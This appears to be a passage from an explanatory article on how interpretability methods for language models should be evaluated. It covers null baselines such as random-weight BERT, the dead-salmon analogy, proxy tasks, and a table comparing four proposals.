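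Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025, which they called "pragmatic". According to Orgad and colleagues, their approach focuses on solving specific problems instead of only reverse-engineering models. It relies on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real problem and quickly show whether an idea is working.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a comparison with a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 100 unrelated signals at the usual 5% level should produce about five false positives.

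Interpretability methods can produce seemingly meaningful results even on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an analysis of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this to some extent. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance correlations. The probe's success may survive the correction, since even a random network preserves some information about the words in its input, which the probe can learn from.

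The remedy is to run the same analysis on a null baseline, a system that lacks what the researcher claims to have found. If a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 92% accuracy and from a random copy with 85%, only the seven-point difference is evidence of something the model learned. Such checks can take little compute. If the trained model scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Other null baselines include shuffled labels and partly trained copies of the model, and each rules out a different alternative explanation.

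### Where the proposals conflict

All these proposals require researchers to fix something before they judge a method, but the proposals differ on what to fix and what to compare the method with.

| Proposal | What researchers fix first | What they compare the method with |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Chen and colleagues | A target use case | Simpler diagnostic tools and other explanation methods |
| Orgad and colleagues | An action and the person who will take it | Prompting, fine-tuning and other standard techniques |
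| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The questions, the form of the explanation and the measure of error | The same analysis of a randomised system |
| *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* | A claim that could turn out to be false | The model's behaviour on new inputs |

A method can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. A probe that beats every random copy has found something real in the model, but it may not help a developer who can get the same result with a prompt. An intervention may also work better than any prompt even if the researcher is wrong about why it works. Orgad and colleagues hope that successful actions will be evidence that an insight reflects how the model really behaves, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null baseline. The experiment on fake hotel reviews supports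 this warning, since random highlighting helped people almost as much as the real heatmap.

The proposals also differ on how many explanations a researcher should report. Méloux and colleagues pointed out that someone who only wants to control a model can use any circuit that works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good circuits, because picking one would suggest that the evidence favored it over the others. A null baseline doesn't solve this problem, since all the circuits in the set may do better than a random network.

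Researchers also disagree about which aims should count. Orgad and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who see safety as the only goal worth acting on, and report a worry that work on performance is "dual use", meaning it can do harm as well as good. Orgad and colleagues want to count better performance as well as safety. Naming the aim does not resolve this dispute, because both sides already know what each method is for and disagree about whether that aim is worth pursuing.
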